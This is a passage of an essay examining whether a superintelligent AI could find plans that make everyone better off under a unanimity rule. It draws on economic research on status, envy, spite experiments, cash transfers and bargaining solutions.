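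Hirsch expected relative position to matter more as societies grew richer. *On relative income and life satisfaction* (2025) tested this in 101 countries and found that relative income affects life satisfaction less in rich countries than in poor ones, while absolute income affects it more. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also found a stronger link between rank and life satisfaction in poorer countries, and a link about 80% weaker in the countries with the highest civic engagement. If Nadia's concern for rank fell by that much and her concern for income stayed the same, about three times her income would compensate her, rather than 290 times. It is unclear whether civic life causes the difference, but people probably do not have to care about rank as much as they do now.

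### Growing richer in the same order

Drexler's suggested answer, in the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, is that AI could end poverty "while preserving relative wealth". Billionaires would still be the richest and could build starships, while the world's poorest people would have orbital spacecraft. This is like multiplying every income by 1,000. Everyone would keep their wealth rank, their share of total wealth and their ability to outbid people poorer than them.

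Equal growth in incomes preserves only the part of status that comes from money. Nadia is proud that people need her as a surgeon, and if AI replaced her, a fortune wouldn't make her needed again. People's income ranks also change over their lives. A medical student may be near the bottom today and expect to be near the top at fifty. If the baseline is a world without superintelligence, the AI has to preserve the rise she would have had, which means predicting careers that will never happen.

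Keeping the order also conflicts with the wishes of people who want less inequality. Suppose a billionaire has $1 billion and a farmer has $1,000. If both fortunes grew a thousandfold, the gap would widen from about $1 billion to about $1 trillion. Someone who measures inequality by ratios would see no change, because the billionaire would still have a million times as much. But even that person might prefer life today, when a future government could still reduce inequality, to a plan that made it permanent. If people who want less inequality refuse any plan that preserves Ana's share, and Ana refuses any plan that reduces it, no plan can get unanimous agreement.

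Dislike of inequality isn't confined to the poor or to one political side. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) estimated the British public's inequality aversion at 0.60 for households with incomes below £20,000 and 0.74 for those with £60,000 or more. Higher values mean more aversion, so the richer respondents, who would gain most from keeping their lead, were if anything more averse to inequality. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) reports that people's aversion to inequality doesn't depend on their politics. These results can't show how many people would prefer no superintelligence at all to an unequal world with one, which is a much stronger position than disliking inequality.

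A compromise would keep the order and narrow the gaps, as in the last row of the table. Ana should lose little if she cares about rank and a lot if she cares about how far ahead she is. The evidence conflicts on whether rank or the size of the gap matters more. In 80% of the countries that Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues studied, rank was more closely linked to well-being than absolute income or the income gap with richer people. Freer, Friedman and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026).

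In one experiment, people earned money at a task and then chose how much to spend on "decals", digital badges that the rest of their group could see and that had no other use. In later rounds, participants could change their purchases after seeing what others had bought. If they had cared only about rank, they would have bought just enough to overtake somebody, but they rarely did. In the model that fitted best, people compare themselves with each member of the group, feeling envy towards those above and pride towards those below, and each extra step of distance matters less.

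In this model, the pride from a lead of x units is 1 − e^(−cx), where c measures how quickly pride levels off. With c = 0.6, the value in the paper's illustration, a lead of ten units gives a pride of 0.998 and a lead of five gives 0.950. Halving a lead that large therefore reduces the leader's pride by only about 5%. So even if people care how far ahead they are, an AI could narrow large gaps a great deal and give the people at the top fairly little in return. The compromise would still fail if one of them cared only about the size of the lead.

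In his 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes that concern for status can limit agreement and that growth eases the problem only "to some degree". He considers the desire for power over others a more serious problem. In the talk, he says people object to others' wealth because the wealthy tend to use it at their expense. If so, the defences his argument from abundance already relies on would remove much of the objection to a fixed order. They would also frustrate anyone who wants to be rich to control other people.

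### Having more than one ladder

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that differences in self-esteem would be smaller in a society whose members disagreed about which qualities matter. One person could be proud of her chess and another of his singing. Each ranking would still be zero-sum, but different people could be near the top of different rankings.

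Suppose everyone has an independent, random place in each of k status rankings and cares only about their best one. On average, a person's best place is k/(k + 1) of the way up, which is the 50th percentile with one ranking and the 90th with nine. The chance of being in the lower half of every ranking is 1/2^k, so with 33 rankings, the expected number of such people among 8.2 billion is just under one. By the same measure, getting everyone into the top 1% of at least one ranking would take about 2,270 rankings, which is probably fewer than the number of hobbies.

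Real status ladders aren't independent, since health, intelligence and money help people climb many of them at once. People also rank the ladders themselves, and most would rather be a famous scientist than the best marrow grower in the county. Respondents in the 1998 survey found attractiveness and intelligence the most positional qualities, and both are hard to ignore in favour of a hobby.

New status hierarchies can also hurt people at the top of existing ones. A film star is famous because millions of people watch the same films. If those people split into thousands of small groups with their own celebrities, the star might still be the best-known actor but would have a much smaller audience. Under a unanimity rule, the star could veto an AI plan to encourage this split, but could not stop people from losing interest on their own.

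Nozick's idea is more promising if people already compare themselves mostly with friends and colleagues. An AI could then help them find circles in which their talents count for more, without changing anyone's place in the national ranking.

### Games and virtual worlds

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where nobody needs human labour and people can change human nature. Bostrom discusses two limits on such a world: positional goods, such as coming first in a contest, and control over other people. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says he thinks Bostrom underplays both. He adds that if some groups, human or artificial, keep reproducing, they will eventually fill the available space and compete for ordinary resources again.

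Bostrom sees sports and games as one source of purpose in utopia. Only one runner can win a race, but the losers may still prefer running it to having no race. A contest can therefore be a Pareto improvement even though the number of top places is fixed, provided people join by choice and don't mind too much where they finish.

In his review of *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest could buy the best body and win. In Nozick's terms, sport would then stop being a separate dimension of status and become another measure of wealth. Rules could require equal bodies, but Alexander expects players to compete mostly over how to interpret the rules.

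Alexander also wonders whether people might live in simulations, for example by spending a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of their former lives. Everyone could be emperor in a private world with artificial subjects. This would satisfy people who want the experience of high status, but not those who want real people to admire them. If the artificial subjects were conscious, they would themselves be people of low rank, and their interests might count against the plan.

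The decals that Freer and colleagues sold are a simple form of virtual status. People paid real money for them, and paid more when others in their group could see who had bought what. So they seem to have been paying partly for an audience of real people, though some also bought decals when the group was anonymous. When the others' average spending rose, people raised their own by about the same amount.

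That response makes people compete for virtual status as they do for any other kind. If every member of a group spends £1 more, the gaps between them stay the same and each is £1 poorer. Option search could therefore propose that everyone spend £1 less, provided everyone already spends at least £1. The gaps would again stay the same, but each person would be £1 richer, so the agreement would be a Pareto improvement even for people who care a lot about status. Frank makes a similar case for a tax in *Are Positional Externalities Different?*. He argues that people's efforts to get ahead impose real economic costs on others, and he would tax those efforts much as governments charge firms for pollution. But under a unanimity rule a tax would need everyone's consent, and sellers of status goods would lose from it unless buyers shared some of their savings with them.

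## Envy and spite

A person who dislikes falling behind may still welcome growth that makes everybody richer by the same amount. Some people are hostile enough to turn down money if someone they hate would also get some. In the cake example, one such person only made agreement harder, but two made it impossible. The outcome depends on how strong the hostility is and whether it is mutual.

### Two people

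Let Ana's wealth be x₁ and Ben's be x₂, and suppose each is worse off when the other gets richer:

u₁ = x₁ − a·x₂

u₂ = x₂ − b·x₁

The envy weight a is the number of pounds Ana needs to make up for Ben gaining one pound. It is also the most she would pay to make him a pound poorer, so in this model an envious person is always somewhat spiteful.

Suppose the economy grows, and Ana gains y₁ while Ben gains y₂. Ana is better off only if y₁ > a·y₂, and Ben only if y₂ > b·y₁. Together these conditions require y₁ > ab·y₁, which is possible only if ab < 1. If a is 2 and b is 0.3, for example, Ana needs more than £2 for every £1 Ben gains, and Ben is still better off if she gains up to £3.33. A split of £2.50 to £1 therefore makes both better off, even though Ana's hostility is severe.

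If ab is greater than 1, no growth can make both people better off, but losing money can. Suppose a and b are both 2, and each person loses £1,000. Each is £1,000 worse off from their own loss but £2,000 better off from the other's, so under a unanimity rule both would vote to burn the money. When ab is exactly 1, the best they can both do is stay level, as the two fanatics did.

This condition does not depend on the size of the economy, so if ab is above 1, a thousandfold expansion is no more acceptable than a tiny one.

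### From two people to a village

With n people, the weights form a square table A, whose entry a_ij is how much person i minds each extra pound that person j gets. The entries are zero or more, and each person's entry for themselves is zero. If y lists everybody's gains, Ay lists how much each person minds the others' gains, and everyone is better off if y is greater than Ay in every row. Such gains exist exactly when the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some nonzero list v satisfies Av = λv, meaning that multiplying v by A only rescales it.

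To see why 1 is the limit, suppose an AI wants to leave everybody £100 better off. It gives each person £100. They all mind what the others got, so it pays them for that in a second round, and then has to pay them for minding the second round. The total bill is

g + Ag + A²g + A³g + …

where g is the list of £100 payments. If the largest eigenvalue is below 1, the rounds shrink towards nothing and the bill is finite. If it is 1 or more, they never die away.

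This shows that one way of paying fails, but every other way fails too. A theorem by the mathematicians Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius guarantees a set of weights w, none of them negative and not all zero, for which the weighted sum of everybody's changes in welfare equals (1 − λ) times the weighted sum of their gains in wealth, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. If λ is 1 or more and nobody gets poorer, that sum can't be positive, so somebody fails to benefit. (When λ is exactly 1, these are the cancelling weights of Gordan's theorem.)

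Suppose that in a village of three, Chloe minds each extra pound of Ana's or Ben's as much as she enjoys one of her own, so her weight on each of them is 1. Ana and Ben mind less, each with a weight of 0.2 on the other two. The table shows how three plans change each person's welfare, in pounds. It also shows the changes if Ana and Ben come to resent Chloe more and their weight on her rises to 0.5.

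| Plan | Ana and Ben, if they mind Chloe at 0.2 | Ana and Ben, if they mind Chloe at 0.5 | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains £1,000 | +600 | +300 | −1,000 |
| Ana and Ben gain £1,000 each, Chloe gains £3,000 | +200 | −700 | +1,000 |
| Ana and Ben lose £1,000 each, Chloe loses £1,800 | −440 | +100 | +200 |

With the milder weights, the largest eigenvalue is 0.74. Chloe would veto equal growth, but the second plan suits all three. To make each of them exactly £100 better off, the AI would have to give Ana and Ben £300 each and Chloe £700, so most of the money compensates them for what the others receive. With the stronger weights, the eigenvalue is 1.1. No plan that makes the village richer helps everyone, and the only one of the three plans that would pass unanimously makes everybody poorer. Plans that make the village richer stop being able to help everyone when Ana's and Ben's weight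 on Chloe reaches 0.4.

A rougher test uses only each person's row total, which is how much they would mind if everyone else got a pound. The largest eigenvalue always lies between the smallest and largest row totals. An equal gain for all makes everyone better off if every total is below 1, but no distribution of gains can do so if every total is above 1. Chloe's total is 2, which is why she needs a larger gain than the others.

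### One-way spite and spite that comes back

If no chain of resentment leads back to the person it started with, the largest eigenvalue is zero, however strong the resentment is. Everyone can then gain, but the sums needed may be enormous. Suppose ten people are in a chain, and each person minds the wealth of the person in front, with a weight of 10, and nobody else's. If the first person gets £1, the second needs more than £10 to be better off, the third more than £100, and the tenth more than £1 billion.

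If the first person minds the tenth one's wealth very slightly, the chain becomes a ring. Whether growth can help all ten then depends on the product of the weights around the ring. Nine weights of 10 multiply to a billion, so a tenth weight of one billionth is enough to stop growth from helping all ten, even though no two of them resent each other. A careful AI would have to look for loops of resentment as well as feuding pairs, and it could miss a loop if it ignored very faint feelings.

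But a loop rules out only growth that makes everyone strictly better off, and a Pareto improvement can leave some people as they are. If two brothers hate each other and don't care how rich anyone else is, an AI could leave their wealth unchanged and enrich everyone else. It might also find benefits that neither brother begrudges the other, such as a cure for their mother.

It could also let both brothers gain by giving money away. Suppose their weights on each other are both 2, and each gives £1,000 to a neighbour whose gain neither of them minds. Each brother enjoys the other's loss twice as much as he dislikes his own, so both are better off, and the neighbour has £2,000. The economist Geoffrey Brennan examined this kind of possibility in 1973. Other economists had pointed out that altruism can make redistribution a Pareto improvement, because a rich person may like to see a poor one helped,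 and Brennan extended the argument to malice and envy. He defined malice as disliking another person's income as such, and envy as a dislike that grows as the other person gets richer.

The neighbour is essential to this trick. If each brother minded everybody's wealth, they could only burn the money.

### What markets reveal and conceal

In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (2009; final version 2011), Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues asked what happens to the standard theory of markets when people care about what others have. One of their examples is a "Hateful Society" of two people with weights of 2 on each other. Its Pareto frontier includes the outcome in which neither consumes anything and all the goods go to waste, because any consumption would hurt at least one of them.

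To exclude such cases, they assume "social monotonicity", which means that any increase in resources can be shared out so that everyone is better off. For the linear preferences above, this is the eigenvalue condition. Under social monotonicity, every outcome on the frontier also uses resources efficiently in the ordinary sense, and a market can reach any of these outcomes if a government first makes suitable transfers. A market left alone won't necessarily reach one.

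They also note that most of the models economists use for envy and fairness satisfy the condition. In a common one, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people suffer from the gap between themselves and others. Suppose Ana is poorer than Ben and dislikes the gap with strength α, so her welfare is x₁ − α(x₂ − x₁). Collecting terms gives (1 + α)x₁ − αx₂, so in the terms used above her envy weight is α/(1 + α), which is below 1 however large α is. If α is 10, the weight is 0.91. Someone who cares only about their own wealth and the gaps will always welcome an equal gain for everyone, because it leaves the gaps unchanged. A person would refuse it only if they disliked other people's prosperity even when it didn't lower their own relative position.

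That kind of hostility would be hard to detect. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that if the way Ana ranks her own possible purchases doesn't depend on what others have, she shops like a selfish person with the same tastes. In the first formula above, the weight a affects how happy she is but not what she buys, so a superintelligence couldn't learn it from even a complete record of purchases. It would have to watch how people vote, or what they do when they get a chance to harm each other.

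The same paper has a result that bears on Brennan's argument. In several standard models where people care moderately about what others can afford, any redistribution of income in a large economy leaves somebody worse off. An AI therefore shouldn't expect people's feelings about each other to create many opportunities to help some people without hurting others.

All this assumes the weights are fixed, but they may change as people get richer. Suppose two people have welfare ln x − 0.01z, where x is a person's own wealth, z is the other's, and both start at 1. Each extra unit of wealth adds less to its owner's welfare than the last, but takes just as much from the other person's. Equal growth helps both until they are 100 times as rich, then hurts both. At 1,000 times, they are worse off than at the start. Under a unanimity rule, growth would stop at 100. This wouldn't happen if resentment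 wore off as fast as enjoyment. But abundance could create conflict between people who get used to their own luxuries and not to their neighbour's.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

Economists have measured hostility directly by letting people pay to make others poorer. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes an experiment in which 116 people at Warwick University, most of them students, sat at screened-off computers in groups of four and won money by betting. Two of the four also received extra money, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. By the end, the favoured players had about £11 each and the others about £6.

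Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price the experimenters set between 2p and 25p per pound. Nobody could gain money this way, but 62.5% of players did it, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Some must have misunderstood the rules, but when Zizzo and Oswald gave extra explanations and left out people who seemed confused, more than half still destroyed others' money.

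Surprisingly, people were about as likely to burn others' money at a price of 25p as at 2p. The average amount destroyed stayed at roughly £5.60 up to a price of 10p, but fell to about £3.10 at 25p. At 25p, players spent around 15% of their own earnings on making others poorer.

This fits the envy weights badly. In the linear model, a player burns a rival's pound only if their weight on that rival is greater than the price, so fewer people should burn money as the price rises. Some players may have enjoyed the burning itself or wanted to protest. Such people may not mind a neighbour's wealth at all when they have no way to destroy it, in which case their weights are lower than their behaviour suggests.

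The players also cared where the money came from. Those who had received no gifts destroyed roughly one extra unit of a rival's money for each unit the rival had been given, but much less for each unit the rival had won by betting. Players who had received gifts were more likely to destroy money that others had won by betting, apparently because they expected to be attacked themselves. One of them explained that he "fried them first" because he had known what was coming.

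Fortunes handed out by a superintelligence would be gifts, and people resent someone else's larger gift more than someone else's larger winnings. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews a related experiment in which people were willing to pay to reduce the earnings of others who had used AI language models to do a task. Their motive seemed to be a feeling that the others had taken a shortcut, rather than envy of their money.

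### Destruction without envy or unfairness

Inequality and unfair gifts could explain most of what happened at Warwick. Abbink and Sadrieh tried to remove those motives in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008). Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by rating magazine advertisements, and after each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings at no cost to themselves. Partners could expect to earn the same on average.

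Students destroyed their partner's money in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see who did it. The figure rose to 39.4% in another version, where chance also destroyed some of the partner's money, so a student could pass off the damage as bad luck. Poorer students were no more destructive than richer ones, which counts against envy as the reason. But destroying the money cost the students nothing, so the result shows only that these students' weights were above zero.

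In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), participants played once and had to give up some of their own money to destroy another participant's. Jeon and Mago report that the cost was a fifth of the damage, and that 25.8% of participants paid it when they could hide what they had done and 10% when they couldn't.

Fear drove much of this destruction. More than half of those who destroyed money in the hidden version expected their partner to do the same to them, and in the open version 86% did. Experimenters can remove the fear by letting only one of the two players attack. In one such game, nobody attacked when the other player couldn't, but 78% did when either could strike first. In a similar game, the attack rate was 4% when the other player couldn't attack and about half when either could. When players in that game could buy protection, most of those who would have attacked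 bought it instead. But in other one-sided experiments, 11% to 15.5% of people destroyed a stranger's money for no apparent reason.

This is fairly good evidence for Drexler's argument that secure defences would make other people's wealth easier to accept. If an AI could protect everyone from everyone else, people who attack out of fear would have no reason to, leaving only the smaller group who attack a helpless partner.

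*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025), a meta-analysis of 95 studies with 24,086 participants, found that people harmed others in 29% of the chances they had and destroyed about 20% of the maximum possible. The rate of harm varied widely between games. It was 60% in games built around feuds and 14% in decisions where people could punish each other after a chance to cooperate. Field experiments found more harm than laboratory ones, so the behavior isn't limited to students in laboratories. The results show no sign that journals favor papers that report more harm.

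The evidence on how price affects destruction remains weak. Across all 95 studies, charging people to destroy money made no clear difference. In the 51 studies most like those described above, people destroyed money less often when they had to pay for it, but the amounts they destroyed were not clearly smaller. Karakostas and colleagues could only compare free destruction with costly destruction, because the studies set their prices in too many different ways.

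Circumstances seem to affect spite more than price does. People destroyed money less often when they thought everyone had earned it under fair rules. Among herders in southern Namibia, 40% of those from areas with poor grazing reduced a partner's income, compared with 23% from better areas, which suggests that abundance itself might make people less spiteful. Teenagers in eastern Slovakia who saw their peers being destructive copied them more than twice as often when the victim was Roma, but they hardly discriminated when their peers were peaceful.

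None of this shows hostility strong enough to stop growth from helping two people. That would require the product of their weights to be at least 1, so at least one of them would have to be willing to pay £1 or more to destroy £1 of the other's money. The highest price at Warwick was 25p. If two people each have a weight of 0.25, the product is only about 0.06, and both can gain from new wealth shared in any ratio up to four to one.

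One experiment in Jeon and Mago's review comes closer to the right test, because anyone who destroyed money lost as much as each other member of the group did. A person would therefore destroy money only if the weights they put on the others' losses added up to more than 1. When the experimenters described the money as common property, almost nobody destroyed any. That description probably discouraged destruction, but the result fits the view that few people would refuse an equal gain for everyone.

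### When the neighbours get the money

Laboratory stakes are a few pounds, but in rural Kenya a charity gave randomly chosen poor households cash worth months of income. In *Your Gain Is My Pain* (2015), Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro report that people became less satisfied with their lives when their neighbours got richer. They report that this effect was larger than the benefit of receiving money oneself, and that it was strongest among those who had received nothing.

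Taken at face value, this means that villagers' weights on their neighbours added up to more than 1, and that making a whole village equally richer would have left its people less satisfied, but there are good reasons to doubt that reading. The effect faded as people got used to the change. Neighbours of recipients also consumed and owned somewhat less than before, so part of their dissatisfaction may have come from being poorer and not from envy. Satisfaction scores also don't measure how people would vote, since someone who feels worse when the neighbours get a new roof might still not want anyone to take it away.

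*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), a larger study by Dennis Egger, Haushofer and three colleagues, had much more hopeful results. It followed one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 households in 653 Kenyan villages. The recipients spent much of the money locally, so other households also consumed more, while prices hardly rose. The study found no sign that wellbeing had suffered in households that received no payment.

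The two results are compatible if people resent a neighbour's windfall mainly when they get nothing from it. That would support paying everyone something, which a unanimity rule requires anyway. But both studies report averages, which can stay the same even if some people become resentful and others are pleased.

### From averages to a veto

In an experiment, Beckman, Zheng and colleagues (2002) measured how many people opposed changes that gave somebody more money and nobody less. Opposition reached 60% in some cases. It fell to 10% overall when people had to decide before knowing their own position, as Buchanan and Tullock imagined voters doing when they choose a constitution. Although 90% support is very high by ordinary political standards, a plan with that much support would still fail under a unanimity rule.

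Opposition of that kind may be easy to overcome. Someone can vote against a plan that offers them nothing without losing anything, but if the plan would also make them rich, opposing it out of spite would cost them a fortune. Players at Warwick gave up a few pounds at most, and nobody has tested how many would have given up a sum as large as the price of a house.

How much a person must receive depends on how many people they are hostile to. Suppose someone minds each pound that anyone else gains as much as losing a pounds of their own. They are better off only if they get more than a/(1 + a) of all new wealth, which is one sixth if a is 0.2. Six such people would together need more than all of it. They could therefore stop the other 8.2 billion from gaining anything, even though none of them would pay more than 20p to destroy someone else's pound. A quarter of Abbink and Herrmann's participants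 paid that price to hurt a stranger when they could hide what they had done.

The weights from these experiments seem very unlikely to apply to every stranger at once. If they did, the world would be full of people who would veto all economic growth, but most people feel nothing when they read that a distant country has grown richer. Economists' formulas usually account for this by dividing a person's envy among everyone they compare themselves with. On that view, 0.2 is the total weight, not the weight per person, so someone who gets £1 along with everybody else keeps 80p of the benefit. Most of the experiments put people in groups of two or four, so they can't show whether the weight is a total or applies per person.

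But a unanimity rule fails if even half a dozen people really do mind everyone's good fortune, and experiments can't rule such people out, just as a survey couldn't rule out Bob. Ordinary feuds are much less dangerous. If one person in 10,000 would pay more than £1 to cost a particular enemy £1, and one in a hundred of those enemies felt the same way in return, there would be about 4,100 pairs of mutual enemies in the world. An AI could leave each pair as it was and carry on, provided that neither enemy minded what happened to the rest of humanity.

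The voting method would also affect the outcome, because people are nastier when nobody can trace the harm to them or when they act in a group. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, the share who destroyed money rose from about 4% to 13% when they decided in groups. A secret worldwide ballot would make spite untraceable, since nobody could tell which of 8.2 billion voters had said no. Publishing the names of those who refused would probably discourage spite, but it would also expose the people the veto exists to protect, those with an honest reason to refuse, to everyone else's anger.

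## Whether agreement would last beyond the first step

Suppose all 8.2 billion people accept a first plan, and the world becomes a thousand times richer. The AI then proposes a second plan. People who had little to lose by agreeing to the first now have a great deal to lose, and if they refuse the second, they keep whatever they agreed to the first time.

### Choosing among improvements

Suppose the two parties in Drexler's model, Ana and Ben, start with 0.5 each and have 1,000 to divide. Both gain from any split that gives each of them more than 0.05% of the total, but they always disagree about which of two such splits is better. Their vetoes guarantee each of them only 0.5, or 0.1% of the total between them, so something else has to decide who gets the other 99.9%.

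Economists have proposed several rules for this, known as bargaining solutions. The Nash solution, which Dalrymple chose, picks the option with the largest product of gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, finds the most each person could gain if the other stayed at the baseline, then gives both people the largest possible equal fraction of their own maximum. If Ana and Ben start with 0.5 each and have the same tastes, both rules give them 500 each.

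The rules give different divisions when the starting points are unequal. Suppose Ana has 0.9, Ben has 0.1, both have logarithmic utility, and they can agree to divide a total of 1,000. Ana's utility can rise by at most ln(999.9/0.9), or 7.0, and Ben's by at most ln(999.1/0.1), or 9.2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 91% of that maximum gain, which means 547 for Ana and 453 for Ben. The Nash solution gives them 565 and 435. One simpler rule would add the same amount to both holdings, and another would multiply both by the same number.

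| Rule | Ana and Ben after one bargain | Ana and Ben after two bargains |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount to both | 500 and 500 | 500 and 500 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 547 and 453 | 517 and 483 |
| Nash | 565 and 435 | 526 and 474 |
| Multiply both by the same number | 900 and 100 | 900 and 100 |

Each rule is better for Ana and worse for Ben than the one above it. The choice between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky hardly matters to Ana, since it changes her gain by less than 1%. The choice between the first rule and the last matters much more, especially to Ben, who would get five times as much under the first. Drexler's suggestion to preserve relative wealth amounts to the last rule.

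In the right-hand column, the total first grows to 10 and the pair divide it. That division becomes the baseline when the total grows to 1,000. Under the Nash solution, Ben ends up with 39 more than he would from a single bargain, because the first round makes their starting points for the second more equal. So they would also disagree about how to bargain, since Ana would want to settle everything at once and Ben would want to go in stages.

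The first and last rules give the same result either way. Both are proportional solutions, which fix the ratio of people's gains in advance. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, traces the step-by-step property to a 1977 paper by the economist Ehud Kalai and finds a related advantage. Talks may collapse while people wait to learn whether new options will appear, so they would like a provisional deal to fall back on. Under a proportional solution, they can always find one that leaves everybody better off than the baseline and doesn't change the final outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't guarantee this, so people might refuse a provisional deal for fear of weakening their position later. But proportional solutions require somebody to decide how much gain for Ana matches how much gain for Ben, a kind of comparison the Pareto test was supposed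 to avoid.

Ana and Ben could try to bargain over the rule itself. In 1986 the economist Eric van Damme designed a game in which each party names a solution and their answers determine the division. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, extended the approach to any number of people and any solution they might name, and the result was still the Nash solution. But Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that van Damme's game can produce a result that is not on the Pareto frontier, and proposed a modified one. People would therefore have to agree on which game to play, and Ana has no reason to play a game that leads to 565 if she thinks she can get 900 by holding out.

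An AI could end the argument by making one final offer. Ben would accept 100, or even 1, if the alternative were 0.1. But then the AI, or whoever designed it, would have chosen how to divide nearly all the world's wealth, and the vetoes would hardly have affected that choice.

### After the first settlement

Suppose the AI offers the Nash solution and both accept, so they now hold 565 and 435. These holdings become the new baseline. Until the total grows again, the pair are on the Pareto frontier, and any proposal to move wealth from one to the other would fail, even if they held 999 and 1.

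Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, quote Clark Kerr, a president of the University of California: "The status quo is the only solution that cannot be vetoed." They discuss two complaints against Buchanan's insistence on unanimity for constitutional change. One is that it treats options unequally, since a single supporter can keep the existing arrangement while any replacement needs everyone's consent. The other is that it treats people unequally, since those who like the existing arrangement can impose it on the rest.

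Munger and Vanberg take the complaints seriously, but answer that anyone who wants to override the status quo needs a way to judge its legitimacy that doesn't depend on agreement, and Buchanan doubted that there was one. Everyone consented to the AI's first settlement, which might seem to make this reply even stronger there than for existing constitutions. But Ben only consented to having 435 instead of 0.1, and nobody asked him to choose between 435 and 500.

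Buchanan did think people could sometimes agree to redistribution. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, he imagines two people who would have 10 and 2 under anarchy. They make peace, and the savings on fighting and defence raise their holdings to 15 and 7. Years later, the richer one comes to believe that a return to anarchy would leave them with 6 each. He would then lose 9 if the peace broke down, while the other would lose only 1, so his 15 looks precarious. He may therefore offer to move to 13 and 9. Both prefer this to the risk of collapse, so they unanimously agree to a transfer from rich to poor.

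In a large society, Buchanan writes, the rich person won't voluntarily give anything up as long as he trusts the state that enforces the agreement to protect his 15. He starts to bargain when he suspects that the state is becoming reluctant to defend a division so far from what anarchy would produce. If a superintelligence enforced the first settlement perfectly, the losers could never threaten it, so the winners would never have a reason to reopen it.

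### Why later agreements are harder

In a footnote to his 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler says his argument depends on people facing effectively a single decision about an enormous expansion. He warns that "a series of incremental decisions is not the same as a single decision" about transformative change. People judge gains relative to what they already have, so a second $100 million may matter much more to them once they have the first.

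Splitting up the decision also makes stubbornness less risky, even under ordinary logarithmic utility, because a refusal loses only one step of growth instead of all of it. Suppose Ana and Ben start with 0.5 each, and Ana demands the whole gain while leaving Ben at his baseline. If the total grows from 1 to 1,000 in one step, an equal split raises her utility by 6.9, and a successful demand adds only 0.7 more. She should make the demand only if the chance of refusal is below 9%. If growth comes as ten doublings with a separate negotiation for each, the first equal split raises her utility by 0.7 and a successful demand adds 0.4 more, so she should make the demand if the chance of refusal is below 37%.

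People may also want increasingly different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two moral views that each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists begin with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Further down, the two views "run out of points of agreement", and pursuing one view's best future would rule out the other's.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect disagreement after the first step. People of very different outlooks agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and someone who values satisfied preferences would both cure malaria. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the hedonist may want to turn life into undifferentiated bliss, in which people have few preferences left to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare present moral agreement to people who have walked ten metres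 from the same spot, whose closeness is little evidence of where they will be after 100 miles. Two people walking in directions one degree apart are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Technology that let people change their own minds and bodies could let them diverge in far more directions.

This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that the fork could be very far from today's world. They also ask whether people would agree on the best future, which is more than a unanimity rule requires. Two groups at the fork could still trade, or divide the available resources and pursue separate futures. But they would have run out of easy proposals, the ones everyone wants for their own reasons.

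A further difficulty affects even people who agree most of the time. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2010) study two parties who repeatedly choose between two policies while circumstances change. Switching requires both votes, and whichever policy they adopt stays in force until they agree to switch again. Each party therefore considers how its vote will affect its future bargaining position.

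For example, Ana and Ben must both agree before the sluice gate beside the marsh is moved. One year in ten is dry, and shutting the gate is then worth 1 to each of them. One year in ten is wet, and opening it is then worth 1 to each. In the other eight years, Ana prefers it shut and Ben prefers it open, each by 0.5. If the gate is open when a dry year arrives, Ben would gain 1 that year by agreeing to shut it. But Ana would then refuse to reopen it in a normal year, and on average four normal years pass before the next dry or wet one. Ben would lose 2 over those four years, so he refuses to shut the gate if he cares about future years as much as the current one. If the gate had started shut, Ana would refuse to open it in a wet year for the same reason. The gate therefore never moves, even in years when moving it would benefit both of them.

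In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) show that parties with almost identical preferences can end up in complete gridlock if they are patient enough. The earlier paper extends the model to larger groups and finds that the distortion grows with patience, the length of the relationship and the number of votes required. Very long-lived people planning for thousands of years under a unanimity rule would be near the extreme of all three. However, the model allows only two policies and no payments. If Ana could pay Ben for the right to keep the gate shut, or credibly promise to reopen it, they might avoid gridlock.

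### Settling everything in advance

One reply is to bargain only once, before the gains arrive, over a package that covers the whole future. This would meet Drexler's condition and let the AI pay people while they are still poor enough for payment to matter.

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the date of the bargain would affect who gets what. Suppose someone like the woman who buys comforts first and monuments later has satisfaction ln(c) + m/100, where c is what she spends on comforts and m what she spends on monuments, and her neighbour values every unit equally. If they start with 0.5 each and divide 1,000 by the Nash solution, she gets 285, because her first few units bring her most of her gain. If they wait until each already holds 200, she gets 500, because she would spend anything more on monuments and so also values every further unit equally. She therefore has reason to delay the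 bargain, while her neighbour has reason to press for an early settlement.

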